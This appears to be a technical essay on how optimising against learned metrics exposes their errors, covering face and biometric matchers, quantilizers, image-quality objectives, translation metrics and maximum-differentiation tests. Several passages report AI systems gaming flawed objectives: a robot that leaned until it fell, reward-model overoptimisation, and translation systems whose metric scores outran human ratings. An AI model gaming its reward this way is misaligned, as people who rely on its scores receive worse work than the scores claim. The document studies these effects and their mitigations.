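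The method can find only false matches, because a judge sees a pair only if NeuralHash gives both images the same code. To measure how often NeuralHash gives different codes to copies of an image, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel needed a separate list of images that ought to match. They identified at least 4,629 in the celebrity set, and NeuralHash missed about two thirds of them. It therefore showed both excess invariance (different people sharing a code) and excess sensitivity (near-identical pictures getting different codes) on the same set of photographs. Apple's design also allowed for near matches between codes, which would reduce the misses but add false matches.

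People also produced deliberate NeuralHash collisions within weeks of Apple's announcement. Educated Guesswork calls Apple's derivation of the threshold fairly reasonable when nobody is trying to cause a match, but says it does not work at all when somebody is. Thirty independent accidental matches in one account are very unlikely, but the calculation does not cover deliberate ones.

### The average impostor and the worst input

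Researchers in biometrics have separate measures for these two situations. The usual one is the false acceptance rate, which in a test of the matching software alone is essentially the false match rate described earlier. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, write it as an average over ordinary people:

$$\mathrm{FAR}=\operatorname*{Ave}_{s\in S_h}\;\operatorname*{Ave}_{t\in T_h}\Pr[\text{match}(s,t)].$$

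Here S_h is the set of inputs taken from people and T_h the set of templates that the system stores for them. A "wolf" is an input that falsely matches several people's templates. The wolf attack probability replaces the first average with a maximum:

$$\mathrm{WAP}=\max_{s\in S_A}\;\operatorname*{Ave}_{t\in T_h}\Pr[\text{match}(s,t)].$$

S_A contains every possible input, including artificial ones. The measure still averages over templates because it assumes an impostor who knows how the matcher works but has no sample from the person they want to impersonate.

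The false acceptance rate can never exceed the wolf attack probability, since an average cannot exceed the maximum and S_A includes all of S_h. But the false acceptance rate places no upper limit on the wolf attack probability. A false acceptance rate of 0.1% could mean that each person matches one template in 1,000, or that one person in 1,000 matches everybody. An artificial input that matches everybody would not change the rate, because it is not in S_h, so testing more volunteers would not reveal it.

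In *Security evaluation of a finger vein authentication algorithm against wolf attack*, Otsuka, Ohki and colleagues built a system from a published design that recognises people by the veins in a finger. They tested it with 280 images of 70 fingers. At the threshold they chose, it wrongly accepted 1.6% of impostors and wrongly rejected 1.6% of genuine users, an equal error rate of 1.6%. At the same threshold, the image of one artificial object matched 51.6% of the 280 finger images, about 32 times the rate for ordinary impostors.

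This matcher compared vein patterns by a fixed, hand-designed rule, which the researchers could study for weaknesses. The experiment shows that a working system can have an average of 1.6% and a maximum above 50%, but it is not evidence that a learned metric has a gap of that size.

The gap exists partly because most matchers apply one threshold to every input. *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (Inuma, Otsuka and Imai, 2009) proposes a separate threshold for each input. For an input s, let P_s(x) be the share of templates within distance x of it. The system picks a limit δ, say 0.1%, and sets the threshold for s as high as it can while keeping P_s below δ. An input close to many templates then gets a stricter threshold, and no input can match more than a share δ of the templates. The guarantee requires exact values of P_s for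 every possible input, including strange ones, but in practice a system can only estimate them.

### Learned face matchers

For learned face matching, the evidence is more mixed. A MasterFace is a face image that matches many different people. Earlier work had reported MasterFaces that matched 17–22% of the people in a test set, at a threshold where ordinary impostors succeed 0.1% of the time. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested the published images on six newer face-recognition models, using three collections of photographs. At the same nominal threshold, the images matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about the same as ordinary impostors.

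The earlier researchers had optimised their images for the particular models they tested, whereas Terhörst and colleagues tested newer models that nobody had fitted the images to. Because both things changed at once, the result doesn't show that newer models had fixed the problem. Terhörst and colleagues attributed the earlier success mainly to the fitting. They also expected future models to be even less vulnerable, as models get better at distinguishing between people.

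Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, tested recent models with images fitted to each of them. They also tested Amazon's commercial face-comparison service, but no live system that relies on it. They allowed an impostor 5, 10 or 30 tries and used thresholds at which a random pair of different people matches once in 10,000 or once in 100,000 comparisons. On the open model for which they give the fullest results, the fitted images succeeded up to 9.5 times as often as randomly chosen faces. On Amazon's service, they succeeded 1.75 to 6.57 times as often. The extremes of these ranges are uncertain because the strictest threshold leaves few successes to count. The 1.75, for example, comes from a success rate of 0.014% on 10,572 photographs, or one or two people.

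Images fitted to a different model mostly did worse than images fitted to the matcher under test, which supports Terhörst and colleagues' explanation. They still often did better than random faces, so fitting to one model can partly carry over to another. The fitted images for Amazon's service looked like white men, but they matched some faces of women and of people who were not white. A human judge would have quickly rejected many of those pairs.

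These effects are much smaller than the one in the finger-vein experiment, and the absolute rates stayed low. For Amazon's service at the one-in-10,000 threshold, the random-pair rate implies that an impostor with five tries will succeed at most 0.05% of the time. On one of the two photograph collections, randomly chosen faces succeeded 0.049% of the time and the fitted images succeeded 0.143% of the time.

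## How optimisation moves inputs toward a metric's errors

Choosing inputs for their scores can do far more damage than it did on Amazon's service. But for some ways of choosing, the damage has a limit, which a tester can calculate from the result of a random-pair test.

### How far use can depart from the test

Let P(x) be the probability that the tester draws the pair x, and Q(x) the probability that the same pair comes up in use. The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) gives how many times more likely the pair is in use than in the test. Call the largest such ratio R, and let E be the set of pairs on which the metric and people disagree. The disagreement rate in use is then

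$$Q(E)=\sum_{x\in E}\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x)\;\le\;R\sum_{x\in E}P(x)=R\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the disagreement rate under the test distribution, or the upper limit that a clean random test puts on it. With ε = 0.1%, and no pair more than five times as common in use as in the test, the metric is wrong on at most 0.5% of pairs in use.

The true error rate is usually lower, because it reaches Rε only if every erroneous pair has the largest ratio. The rate even falls if the pairs that become more common are ones the metric gets right. But a tester who knows only ε and R can't guarantee an upper bound below Rε.

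### Keeping the best of n

Suppose an image generator draws n pictures from the test distribution and keeps the one that the metric rates closest to a reference. A picture x can be kept only if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most nP(x). So the density ratio is at most n, and the disagreement rate for kept pictures is at most nε.

How near the rate comes to this limit depends on where the errors sit in the metric's ranking. In the worst case the metric overrates its erroneous region above everything else, so that any candidate from the region beats any candidate from outside it. The winner is then an error unless all n draws miss the region, which gives

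$$\Pr[\text{the winner is an error}]=1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The table compares this with two milder cases, all at ε = 0.1%.

| Candidates (n) | Limit nε | Errors rated above everything | Errors rated just below the best 1% | Errors unrelated to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.003% | 0.1% |

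If a metric is wrong on one random pair in a thousand, using it to pick the best of 1,000 candidates will, in the worst case, produce an error almost two times in three. Keeping that rate below 1% with 1,000 candidates requires an error rate on random pairs below 0.001%. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300,000 test pairs with no errors, compared with 300 if there were no selection.

All four rows start from the same ε, so the plain random score does not distinguish the columns. Sampling by distance band can help if people judge many pairs from the lowest band. The fourth column also shows that damage need not grow with n. A draw of 1,000 almost always includes a candidate from the 1% that the metric scores best, so if the metric is right about that 1%, it is almost always right about the selected candidate.

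### When selection does no harm

A system that selects for small distances favours errors of excess invariance, where the metric wrongly places a picture close. A picture that the metric wrongly places far away, through excess sensitivity, is not selected. If all the errors are of this second kind and rank last, the winner is an error only when all n candidates are, which has probability εⁿ. The system would then discard some good candidates but not show bad ones.

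Even a metric with no badly overrated region will tend to overrate the candidates it scores highest, because part of a high score is luck. Suppose the metric's scores and people's judgments of the candidates both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in score, but only 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 above it in human judgment. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the figures are 3.2 and 0.97. It is therefore normal for the score to rise faster than human ratings. If ratings fall as the score rises, that needs another explanation, such as an overrated region near the top of the score range.

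*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, treats overestimates due to luck and failures at the extremes as different forms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise it. Overestimates due to luck tend to appear under weak optimisation, and failures at the extremes only under stronger optimisation. If that is right, good results at n = 16 are weak evidence that results will be good at n = 1,000.

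### Following the gradient

Developers who train a generator on a metric usually compute the gradient rather than draw candidates and pick one. The gradient shows how a small change to each pixel, or to each weight of the generator, would change the distance. Developers make the changes that reduce the distance, and repeat this many thousands of times.

The colour metric from earlier has an ε of zero on the collected items, whose shape and colour are equal, but an optimiser can still find inputs where the metric is wrong. Suppose the target is (0.2, 0.2) and the optimiser starts from (0.9, 0.9). The learned distance is |c − 0.2|, which has a slope of 1 with respect to colour and 0 with respect to shape, so the optimiser changes only the colour. It stops at (0.9, 0.2), where the learned distance is 0 but the intended distance is still 0.7.

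The test distribution gives that end point a probability of zero. The density ratio there is a positive number divided by zero, so R has no finite value and Rε gives no bound, however small ε is. With real images the ratio may be finite but so large that the bound is still useless in practice. At ε = 0.1%, Rε reaches 100% when R is 1,000, and an error rate can never be higher than that anyway.

Optimisation can still succeed without a bound on the metric's error. It does so if people also judge the images the optimiser reaches to be close to the target, which depends on how well the metric matches human judgement outside the test distribution.

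Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested this directly on 17 image metrics in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*. They started from pure noise or a compressed copy of a photograph, and changed the pixels to reduce the distance the metric measured between the image and the original photograph. With every metric, the final image scored much better than the starting image. For some metrics, such as DISTS and MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales), the process led back to the original. For many others it did not, and the compressed copy often looked worse at the end than at the start.

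Ding and colleagues explain the difference by whether the metric discards information. MS-SSIM and DISTS give different images different internal descriptions, so only the original is at distance zero. The metrics that failed give many images the same description, so optimisation can end at an image other than the original. They give the same explanation for PieAPP, a metric trained on human judgments, which they left out of their main experiment. Yet PieAPP worked well on finished images. On pictures that the main experiment later produced, it matched people's choices 74% of the time for enlarged pictures and 82% for compressed ones, close to LPIPS at 77% and 83%.

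### Quantilizers limit selection on purpose

One remedy for an unlimited density ratio is to cap it. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed doing this with a q-quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the work. A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution that its designer trusts, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

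Each option in that top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, or slightly less at the cut-off, and the rest are never chosen. So R = 1/q, and the expected loss from errors is at most 1/q times the expected loss under the base distribution. For a similarity metric with ε = 0.1%, a 0.1-quantilizer errs at most 1% of the time. This limit holds no matter how many candidates it ranks, but picking the single best of a million candidates raises R to a million.

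A best-of-10 rule also keeps R to 10, but its pick ranks lower on average than the 0.1-quantilizer's, at the top 9% of the base distribution rather than the top 5%. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same cap on harm gets a better expected score than the quantilizer.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the conditions on this guarantee by splitting an action's true value into the score that the designer wrote down and a remainder that the designer left out. If a strategy ever takes an action that the base distribution never produces, the denominator is again zero and the strategy's worst-case performance has no lower limit. The same problem affects the common practice of adding an imitation reward to the score and maximising the sum, because the maximum can still fall on an action that the base distribution never produces. If the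 score only ever underrates actions, and by a limited amount, either full optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, but its score measured only how far it leaned. When a standard learning algorithm fully optimised this score, the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers imitated the best-scoring human demonstrations and did better than full optimisation on all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, the strictest quantilizer was clearly better on the hopping task. Quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task to which Taylor's guarantee applied.

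Quantilizers also give weaker protection when used repeatedly. If a system makes six choices with a 0.1-quantilizer, a particular sequence of choices can become 10⁶ times as likely as under the base distribution, so errors that arise only over a whole sequence can get through. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation reduces a system's performance in harmless cases as well as harmful ones, and does not expect it to be worthwhile.

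### Eleven metrics as training objectives

The main experiment by Ding and colleagues tested how well metrics work when developers train networks on them. It covered eleven metrics and four tasks: removing noise, sharpening blurred photographs, enlarging small ones (super-resolution) and compressing images. For each task, they first trained a network to minimise the mean absolute error (the average difference between pixels). They then trained it further on each metric separately, which produced 44 networks.

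In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric got the best score on that metric, as intended. Then 25 people compared pairs of outputs for 20 test photographs, with the original in view, and chose the better one in each pair. At least five people judged each of the 4,400 pairs.

The table compares the resulting ranks with each metric's correlation with human ratings on TID2013, a standard benchmark with 3,000 distorted versions of 25 photographs.

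| Metric | Correlation on TID2013 | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.89 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| FSIM | 0.85 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| DISTS | 0.83 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GMSD | 0.82 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.82 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| NLPD | 0.81 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Most Apparent Distortion | 0.74 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| CW-SSIM | 0.73 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
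| LPIPS | 0.67 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| VIF | 0.65 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Mean absolute error | not given | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

(Some neighbouring ranks are statistical ties.)

A metric's score on the TID2013 benchmark did not predict its human ranking as a training objective. For the ten metrics with a TID2013 score, the rank correlation between the two was −0.26 for denoising, −0.41 for deblurring and about zero for the other two tasks. With only ten metrics, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. VSI, a hand-designed metric that gives extra weight to the parts of a picture likely to draw the eye, ranked first on the benchmark but never higher than eighth as a training objective. LPIPS ranked second from last on the benchmark but second as a training objective in three of the four tasks.

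The BAPPS ranking better predicted how well metrics worked as objectives, at least for the top two. On its triplets from real image-enlarging software, DISTS and LPIPS agreed with judges most often, and they were also the two best objectives for super-resolution. But of the ten metrics, GMSD ranked third on BAPPS and tenth as an objective, while MS-SSIM ranked last on BAPPS and third as an objective.

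Every network was first trained on the mean absolute error between pixels, so the network in the bottom row of the table, which continued training on that error, serves as a baseline. Six metrics (VSI, FSIM, GMSD, NLPD, CW-SSIM and VIF) ranked below it on all four tasks. In those 24 cases, training on the metric improved the metric's score but produced pictures that people judged worse than the baseline's. For super-resolution, the fitted preference scores imply that people would choose the baseline's picture over VSI's about 94% of the time.

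The two metrics that rely on trained networks, LPIPS and DISTS, mostly did well. For deblurring, the same calculation gives DISTS's picture about a 95% chance of beating the baseline's. Both fell behind the baseline only in denoising, perhaps because they scored leftover noise as texture. This is strong evidence that a benchmark score can mislead about how well a metric works as an optimisation objective, but not that learned metrics are worse objectives than hand-designed ones, since the learned metrics did better here.

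The failures had recognisable causes. FSIM, VSI and GMSD all rely heavily on the strength of local edges, and networks trained on them produced false ripples beside the real edges. GMSD judges an image by how unevenly its edges differ from the original's, so an image with severe but equal damage everywhere gets a perfect score. Ding and colleagues note that standard benchmarks lack some of these artefacts, and that other networks or training methods might have produced different ones.

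They also used each metric to rank the finished networks and compared its ranking with people's. The rank correlation for VSI was 0.16 or lower on every task, against 0.89 on TID2013, while for LPIPS it was between 0.71 and 0.86. The optimised networks' outputs were a new test distribution, and the metrics' earlier scores did not predict how well they would perform on it.

### The same question in 2025

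Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) revisited the problem with newer networks in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*. They built six metrics on the DISTS design, each with a different network, and used each metric to train a modern super-resolution model. One of the six networks had random, untrained weights, and it came last on every benchmark.

The metric came second when used as a training objective. Four automatic raters gave pictures made with it an average score of 58.0, compared with 59.4 for the best metric, 54.4 for one built on the ResNet-50 classifier and 42.0 for one built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. A model trained only on pixel differences scored 52.0, so training with the CLIP-based metric gave worse results than training without a learned metric.

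The differences nearly disappeared when Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a discriminator, a second network that learns during training to distinguish the model's pictures from real photographs. The model then also had to fool it. The five metrics with trained networks all scored between 61.6 and 62.1, and only the random one still lagged, at 55.7. This is probably because the discriminator penalises pictures unlike any photograph, which makes it harder for the optimiser to reach pictures that the metrics misjudge. However, no people judged the pictures. The raters were learned models, which may share some of the metrics' errors.

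### Learned metrics for translation

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation date from 2022 and are about text. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI trained small reward models, which score a language model's answers, to imitate a larger "gold" model that replaced human judges throughout. They then optimised answers against the small models, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score typically rose, peaked and fell. That curve became the standard picture of overoptimisation.

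Newer evidence involving people comes from translation. Learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX score how close a translation is to a reference. A translation system can also use them to choose its output. It generates many candidates, compares each with all the others, and keeps the one with the highest average similarity.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used metrics to pick translations from 128 candidates generated by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They compared the picked translations with the model's ordinary output, produced by taking the most likely word at each step. Picking with MetricX reduced MetricX's own estimate of errors from 1.58 to 0.66. Human raters marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and in general found no improvement from picking with a single metric. In four combinations of metric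 and language pair, the picked translations were significantly worse.

In one Chinese example, a buyer asks whether an online purchase has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. Two of the metrics picked a fluent translation in which the item is out of stock.

A model's ordinary output is a demanding baseline because it is usually better than a random candidate. The picked translations may have been better than the average of the 128 but no better than the ordinary output. Earlier studies had found that picking with one metric did help. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that it helped by making translations more fluent, and that newer models gain little fluency this way but still lose accuracy.

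Choosing translations by several metrics at once avoided the harm. The best method ranked all 128 candidates on each metric and took the one with the best average rank, and people found its translations significantly better than the ordinary output. With this method, a flawed translation has to be overrated by most of the metrics to win. Checking the winner with a different metric worked less well. Six other learned metrics scored the translations picked by MetricX's reference-free version above the ordinary output, but human raters scored them below it.

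Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, found the same effect with only 20 candidates. For English into Chinese, picking translations by COMET raised the COMET score by 1.2 points. A gain of that size normally means that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But two older measures, which count shared words and shared letters, fell by about four points each. COMET's scores for such translations were also inflated compared with human scores. COMET and the letter-counting measure moved in opposite directions on roughly a third of passages, but still agreed on most of the rest.

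A gentler use of metrics did no visible harm. Pombal and colleagues used a learned metric to choose the best 80,000 of 10 million training examples, and trained a small translation model on those. The model trained on COMETKiwi's choices beat one trained on random examples according to every measure, including the two that count words and letters. The metric had selected what the model learned from, not what it finally wrote. (Here too the judges were other metrics.)

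Reinforcement learning optimises toward the metric more strongly than either. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system in the 2025 WMT translation contest, was trained on scores from a learned metric and a language model acting as judge. In *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Zheng (2025) expected this combination to bring the system closer to human preferences. In August, before the human results were in, the contest's organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that automatic rankings might favour systems that use metrics to choose their output.

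The automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later evaluated. Human annotators, whose verdicts Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, mostly placed it lower. These are six of the 15, with scores out of 100:

| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best other system | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place |
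|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

(A range means that the annotators' scores don't separate the systems in it. The places also count a human translator's entry.)

Optimisation is probably not the main cause of the striking Arabic result, since eight other systems also scored below 4 there. The automatic measures seem to have missed a problem common to many systems, perhaps the difference between Egyptian and standard Arabic. Icelandic and Japanese are better examples of a metric score that was high relative to human ratings. But in Italian and Korean, Shy-hunyuan-MT was level with the best. It was also a strong system overall, with the best results in ten language pairs among the systems that kept to the contest's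 limits on size and training data.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues suggest that the training signal may explain the gap. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose outputs. The contest had no version of Shy-hunyuan-MT without that training for people to judge. Its translations may well have improved, but by less than the metrics indicated.

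## Setting two metrics against each other: maximum-differentiation competition

Training a system on a metric tends to expose the metric's errors, but only after someone has built the system. A tester can look for errors earlier by using a second metric to find images on which the two disagree. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) hold the score of one metric, the defender, fixed while altering an image to push the score of another, the attacker, as high and as low as it will go. The two resulting images are equally good by the defender's score and as far apart as possible by the attacker's, so at least one metric is wrong about them. People then compare the images, and their judgments show which metric is wrong.

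The motive for maximum-differentiation competition was the size of the space of images. Sampling each combination of high and low pixel values once would require 2^N images for N pixels, so even a database of millions covers almost none of the space.

### Two models of contrast

Wang and Simoncelli explain the method with a light square of luminance L₂ on a darker background of luminance L₁. One model of perceived contrast is the difference, L₂ − L₁. Another is the ratio (L₂ − L₁)/L₁. Suppose luminance can range from 10 to 100 (the numbers are invented) and the starting image has a background of 20 and a square of 60. The difference is then 40 and the ratio is 2.

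The tester holds the difference fixed by raising or lowering both luminances by the same amount until one reaches a limit, and holds the ratio fixed by multiplying both by the same factor.

| Held fixed | Background | Square | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10 | 50 | 40 | 4 |
| Difference | 60 | 100 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Ratio | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Ratio | 33.3 | 100 | 66.7 | 2 |

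Judges look at the top two stimuli side by side and say which has the stronger contrast, then do the same for the bottom two. If nearly all of them pick (10, 50) over (60, 100), the difference model is wrong, because it rates the two as equal. If their choices between the bottom two split evenly, the result is consistent with the ratio model, which rates those two as equal. A clear preference in both comparisons would refute both models.

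Most random pairs are much less useful. For example, (20, 60) has both a larger difference and a larger ratio than (30, 40), so no answer from the judges could show which model is better.

When each stimulus is described by only two numbers, a tester could cover the whole range with a grid and would not need maximum-differentiation competition. A photograph is described by far too many numbers for a grid to cover the range.

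### Moving along a level set

For images, the tester adds noise to a reference photograph. The noisy image is some distance from the reference under the defender metric, and all images at that same distance form a level set. The program must keep the image on this level set while changing the attacker metric's score.

At each step the program computes two gradients with respect to the pixels, g_D for the defender and g_A for the attacker. Moving along g_A would raise the attacker's distance fastest, but it would usually change the defender's distance too. So the program removes the part of g_A that lies along g_D:

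$$g=g_A-\frac{g_A\cdot g_D}{g_D\cdot g_D}\,g_D.$$

The program then moves the image a small step along g to raise the attacker's distance, or against g to lower it. Because the step is straight and the level set is usually curved, the defender's distance changes slightly. The program corrects this by moving the image along the defender's gradient until the defender's distance returns to its starting value. It repeats these steps until the image stops changing.

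For example, suppose an image has two pixels, with errors a and b. Let the defender be a² + b² and the attacker be a², which ignores the second pixel. At the starting point (3, 4), the defender's distance is 25 and the attacker's is 9. The gradients are g_D = (6, 8) and g_A = (6, 0), so g = (6, 0) − 0.36 × (6, 8) = (3.84, −2.88). A tenth of that step leads to (3.38, 3.71), where the defender's distance rises to 25.2. The correction moves the image to about (3.37, 3.70), which returns the defender's distance to 25 and leaves the attacker's at 11.3. The judges would compare the two images reached by repeating these steps in each direction, which are (5, 0), where the attacker's distance is 25, and (0, 5), where it is 0.

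The method needs gradients for both metrics and can be fiddly to tune. According to *MAD Competition Usage*, the guide for the Python library plenoptic, which implements the method, removing one metric's gradient from the other's works less well for metrics in general. The library instead optimises the attacker's score and penalises any change in the defender's. The user has to find a suitable penalty weight by trial, and it ranges from 1 to 1,000,000 in the guide's four examples.

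### Squared error against SSIM

Wang and Simoncelli tested mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between pixels, against SSIM. They added noise to ten reference photographs at ten strengths, doubling the variance from 1 to 512 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255. From each noisy image they made two pairs, one with the best and worst SSIM at the same MSE and one with the best and worst MSE at the same SSIM, for a total of 200 pairs. Five observers saw every pair twice, with the original in view, and picked the better image.

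At the weakest noise level, the observers could only guess on both kinds of pair. From medium noise up, they easily told the equal-MSE images apart, and at high noise all five agreed that the image with the higher SSIM looked better. They told the equal-SSIM images apart much less reliably. Wang and Simoncelli concluded that SSIM was the better model, especially for strong distortions.

At high noise, the observers' answers on the equal-SSIM pairs also varied a lot from person to person. The average was near 50% at least partly because people saw a difference but disagreed about which image was better, so it doesn't show that the images looked the same. In one printed example, both images have obvious flaws, but one has its flaws concentrated in a few places. Equal scores for such a pair may fairly summarize the group's divided answers, although they don't describe what any one observer saw.

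The panel had only five observers, including Wang, and both researchers had helped design SSIM. This hardly matters, because the result on the equal-MSE pairs was so clear. SSIM had already beaten MSE on LIVE, a database of 779 distorted versions of 29 photographs, so the competition's new contribution was a set of images showing how each metric fails.

### What a visible difference proves, and what its absence doesn't

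If the defender gives two images the same score but people clearly prefer one of them, that single pair establishes that the defender does not order images as people do. This holds even if the attacker is a poor metric or the optimiser did not reach the true extremes of the attacker's score, because the judges are comparing only the two images.

If the two images look equally good, the defender may be right, or the optimiser may have stopped at a local maximum, with a far worse image elsewhere on the same level set. Wang and Simoncelli warn that their procedure can't rule this out and that a negative result may therefore mean nothing. A third possibility is that the attacker responds only to changes people can't see, in which case even its true extremes would look alike.

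A refutation is also only limited evidence against a metric, because almost any metric will fail on some image if the search is free to build one. This is a good reason to vary the strength of the noise, as Wang and Simoncelli did. The tester can then see how much distortion it takes before the failures become visible and how bad they look, and can compare the two metrics this way even if both fail.

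Synthesised images can also look unlike anything a camera would produce. Wang and Simoncelli suggest that one might respond by restricting the range of images to which a metric applies. This is reasonable for a metric that sorts holiday photographs, but less reasonable for one used to train an image generator, because the training can push the generator towards the same strange images.

### Learned metrics in the same contest

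Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, set LPIPS against their own metric, LASI, which describes each pixel by how best to predict it from its neighbours and needs no training data. On BAPPS, LASI averages about 68%, one point below a version of LPIPS without the weights fitted to human judgments. In the competition, each metric exposed failures in the other. Holding the LPIPS score of a noisy patch fixed, the program produced one version clearly closer to the original and another clearly further from it. It did the same with the LASI score fixed. The flaws looked different in the two cases, so Severo and colleagues suggest combining the metrics. They base this on pictures made from ten patches, without a panel of judges.

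The competition can also reveal flaws in the attacker. In *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data*, Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025) used PSNR, a rescaled version of MSE, as a deliberately crude defender. They fixed it at 10 decibels, a typical pixel error of about 32% of the full brightness range, and searched for the image with the smallest distance to the original under each perceptual metric. Their own metric, IEM, comes from a network trained to remove noise. Minimising IEM gave clean pictures that kept the structure of the original, while minimising DISTS gave pictures with obvious artefacts. Minimising other metrics produced artefacts even at 25 decibels, where the typical error is only about 6%.

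If the optimiser came near the minimum for DISTS, DISTS rated a picture with artefacts as closer to the original than a clean picture with the same pixel error. A model trained to minimise such a metric could learn to produce artefacts too. Ohayon and colleagues suggest that IEM might therefore make a robust objective, though they again rely on example pictures rather than a panel.

### Choosing from a pool

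*Group MAD Competition* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2016) selects images from a large collection instead of building them. This removes the need for gradients, which are hard to compute for many metrics, and keeps the images realistic. The method can also compare any number of metrics. *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* (Ma, Duanmu and colleagues) later described the method in full and extended it to photographic beauty and streaming video.

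The procedure is as follows.

1. Run every model on every image in the pool and convert the scores to a common scale from 0 to 100.
2. Take one model as the defender and group the images into levels by its score.
3. Within a level, find the two images that one attacker scores lowest and highest.
4. Repeat this for every attacker and every level, and then with every other model as the defender.
5. Have people judge the selected pairs.

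For their main experiment, Ma and colleagues applied four kinds of distortion at five strengths to 4,744 photographs, producing 94,880 distorted images. They set each of sixteen models against the other fifteen at six levels, which gave 16 × 15 × 6 = 1,440 image pairs. Four of the models compare an image with its original, and the other twelve rate quality from the image alone. Ma and colleagues therefore asked the judges about quality rather than similarity, but the logic of the method is the same.

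One contest was between SSIM and MS-SSIM. With MS-SSIM fixed at 30, the pair that SSIM separated most had SSIM scores of 53 and 13. The two images looked about equally good, which matched their equal MS-SSIM scores. With SSIM fixed at 30, the pair that MS-SSIM separated most had MS-SSIM scores of 78 and 13. These two images looked drastically different despite their equal SSIM scores, so SSIM failed the test that MS-SSIM had passed.

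Thirty-one people rated all the pairs on a slider from −100 (left image better) to 100 (right image better). Ma and colleagues excluded one person, whose ratings were too often far from everyone else's, and about 1.4% of the remaining ratings.

### Aggressiveness and resistance

To summarise the ratings, Ma and colleagues compute two numbers for every pair of models. Let q_ijk be the judges' average preference, on a scale from −1 to 1, for the image that attacker i scored higher, when model j defends at level k. Let w_jk be the number of images in that level. The aggressiveness of i against j is

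$$a_{ij}=\frac{\sum_k w_{jk}\,q_{ijk}}{\sum_k w_{jk}},$$

and the resistance of i, when it defends against j, is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_k w_{ik}\,(1-|q_{jik}|)}{\sum_k w_{ik}}.$$

Suppose a defender has three levels with 1,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images, and the judges' preferences are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2 (invented figures). The attacker's aggressiveness is (800 + 1,200 − 200)/5,000 = 0.36, and the defender's resistance is 1 − (800 + 1,200 + 200)/5,000 = 0.56. The negative preference at the third level means that the judges preferred the image the attacker had scored lower. This lowers both results, because the attacker got the order wrong and the defender scored two visibly different images as equal. Without such reversals, the attacker's aggressiveness and the defender's resistance would add up to 1.

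Ma and colleagues then combine these numbers into two overall rankings of the models, one as attackers and one as defenders, which can differ. A model that is accurate on most images but very wrong on a few will do well as an attacker and badly as a defender, because searches using the other models as attackers will find those few images.

### How the sixteen models did

MS-SSIM performed best. Models that compare an image with its original generally did better than those that don't, which is unsurprising because they have more information.

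Most models fitted to human ratings by machine learning did poorly on the larger collection of images, despite outstanding results on the usual small databases, which resemble the models' training data. Ma and colleagues had trained them on LIVE, which has 29 original photographs, and suspect that they overfitted. These were models of the 2010s, and most relied on hand-designed features, so the result is no guide to how a modern network would do.

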